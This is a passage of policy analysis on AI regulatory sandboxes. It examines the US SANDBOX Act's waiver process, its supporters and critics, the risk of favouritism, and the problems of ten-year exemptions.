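How much the bias of a volunteer sample matters depends on how governments use the results. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026), the legal scholar Nikita Divissenko reads the proposal as "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification", and he welcomes it. If he is right, governments will often use lessons from sandboxes to support removing or relaxing a rule. The bias is most dangerous in that use, because a rule that careful firms don't need may still restrain careless ones.

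### The US SANDBOX Act

US Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act on 10 September 2025. It would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules through a program in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Legisletter's *S. 2750*, a summary of the bill, lists deadlines as short as 90 days and waivers lasting up to ten years in total. The program would end after 12 years. The summary records no action since the bill was referred to a Senate committee on the day Cruz introduced it. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

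According to *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, from the free-market R Street Institute, OSTP would work with federal agencies to evaluate each request for a two-year waiver, which it could then extend. The test is mainly about risk, and Nextgov/FCW's *Draft bill from Ted Cruz would establish a federal AI sandbox* (2025) describes a review of whether the applicant's software poses health and safety risks, among other dangers. A company with a waiver could test its product or offer it to consumers "on a limited basis" without following the waived provisions.

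Cruz argues that the bill would let developers experiment "while still preserving accountability", in the words of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The announcement cites Utah, which opened a sandbox for all industries in 2021, and financial sandboxes abroad. In the committee's *WTAS*, a collection of supporters' statements, the chip designer Arm praises the "transparent waiver process", and another supporter expects the bill to help start-ups.

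Critics expect it to help the largest companies instead. The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, warned that the administration could "dole out favors to Big Tech companies", as reported in *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*. The group suggested that smaller AI firms, unable to afford political donations, could be left under stricter rules. Nobody has received a waiver, so this is a prediction, but Duchin and Sosyura's findings on politically connected banks make it plausible. The White House is also closer to electoral politics than a financial regulator is.

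The bill contains some useful limits. A test based on risk leaves officials less room for personal preference than one based on novelty, and a deadline stops them from leaving a disfavoured firm's application unanswered. But neither would show whether similar requests got the same answer. OSTP would have to report to Congress on which waivers it had granted and how effective they were. To check for favouritism, Congress would also need to see the refusals and the reasons for them.

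The reports could improve the evidence if they included the number of users and the harm they suffered. But OSTP would be evaluating its own program, as the FCA plans to do with AI Live Testing. The length of the waivers is a more basic problem. A six-month test ends before a firm can build much of a business on it, but a company with a ten-year exemption would have customers, staff and investors who depended on it. If officials then learned that the waived rule had been useful, they would find it much harder to bring back.
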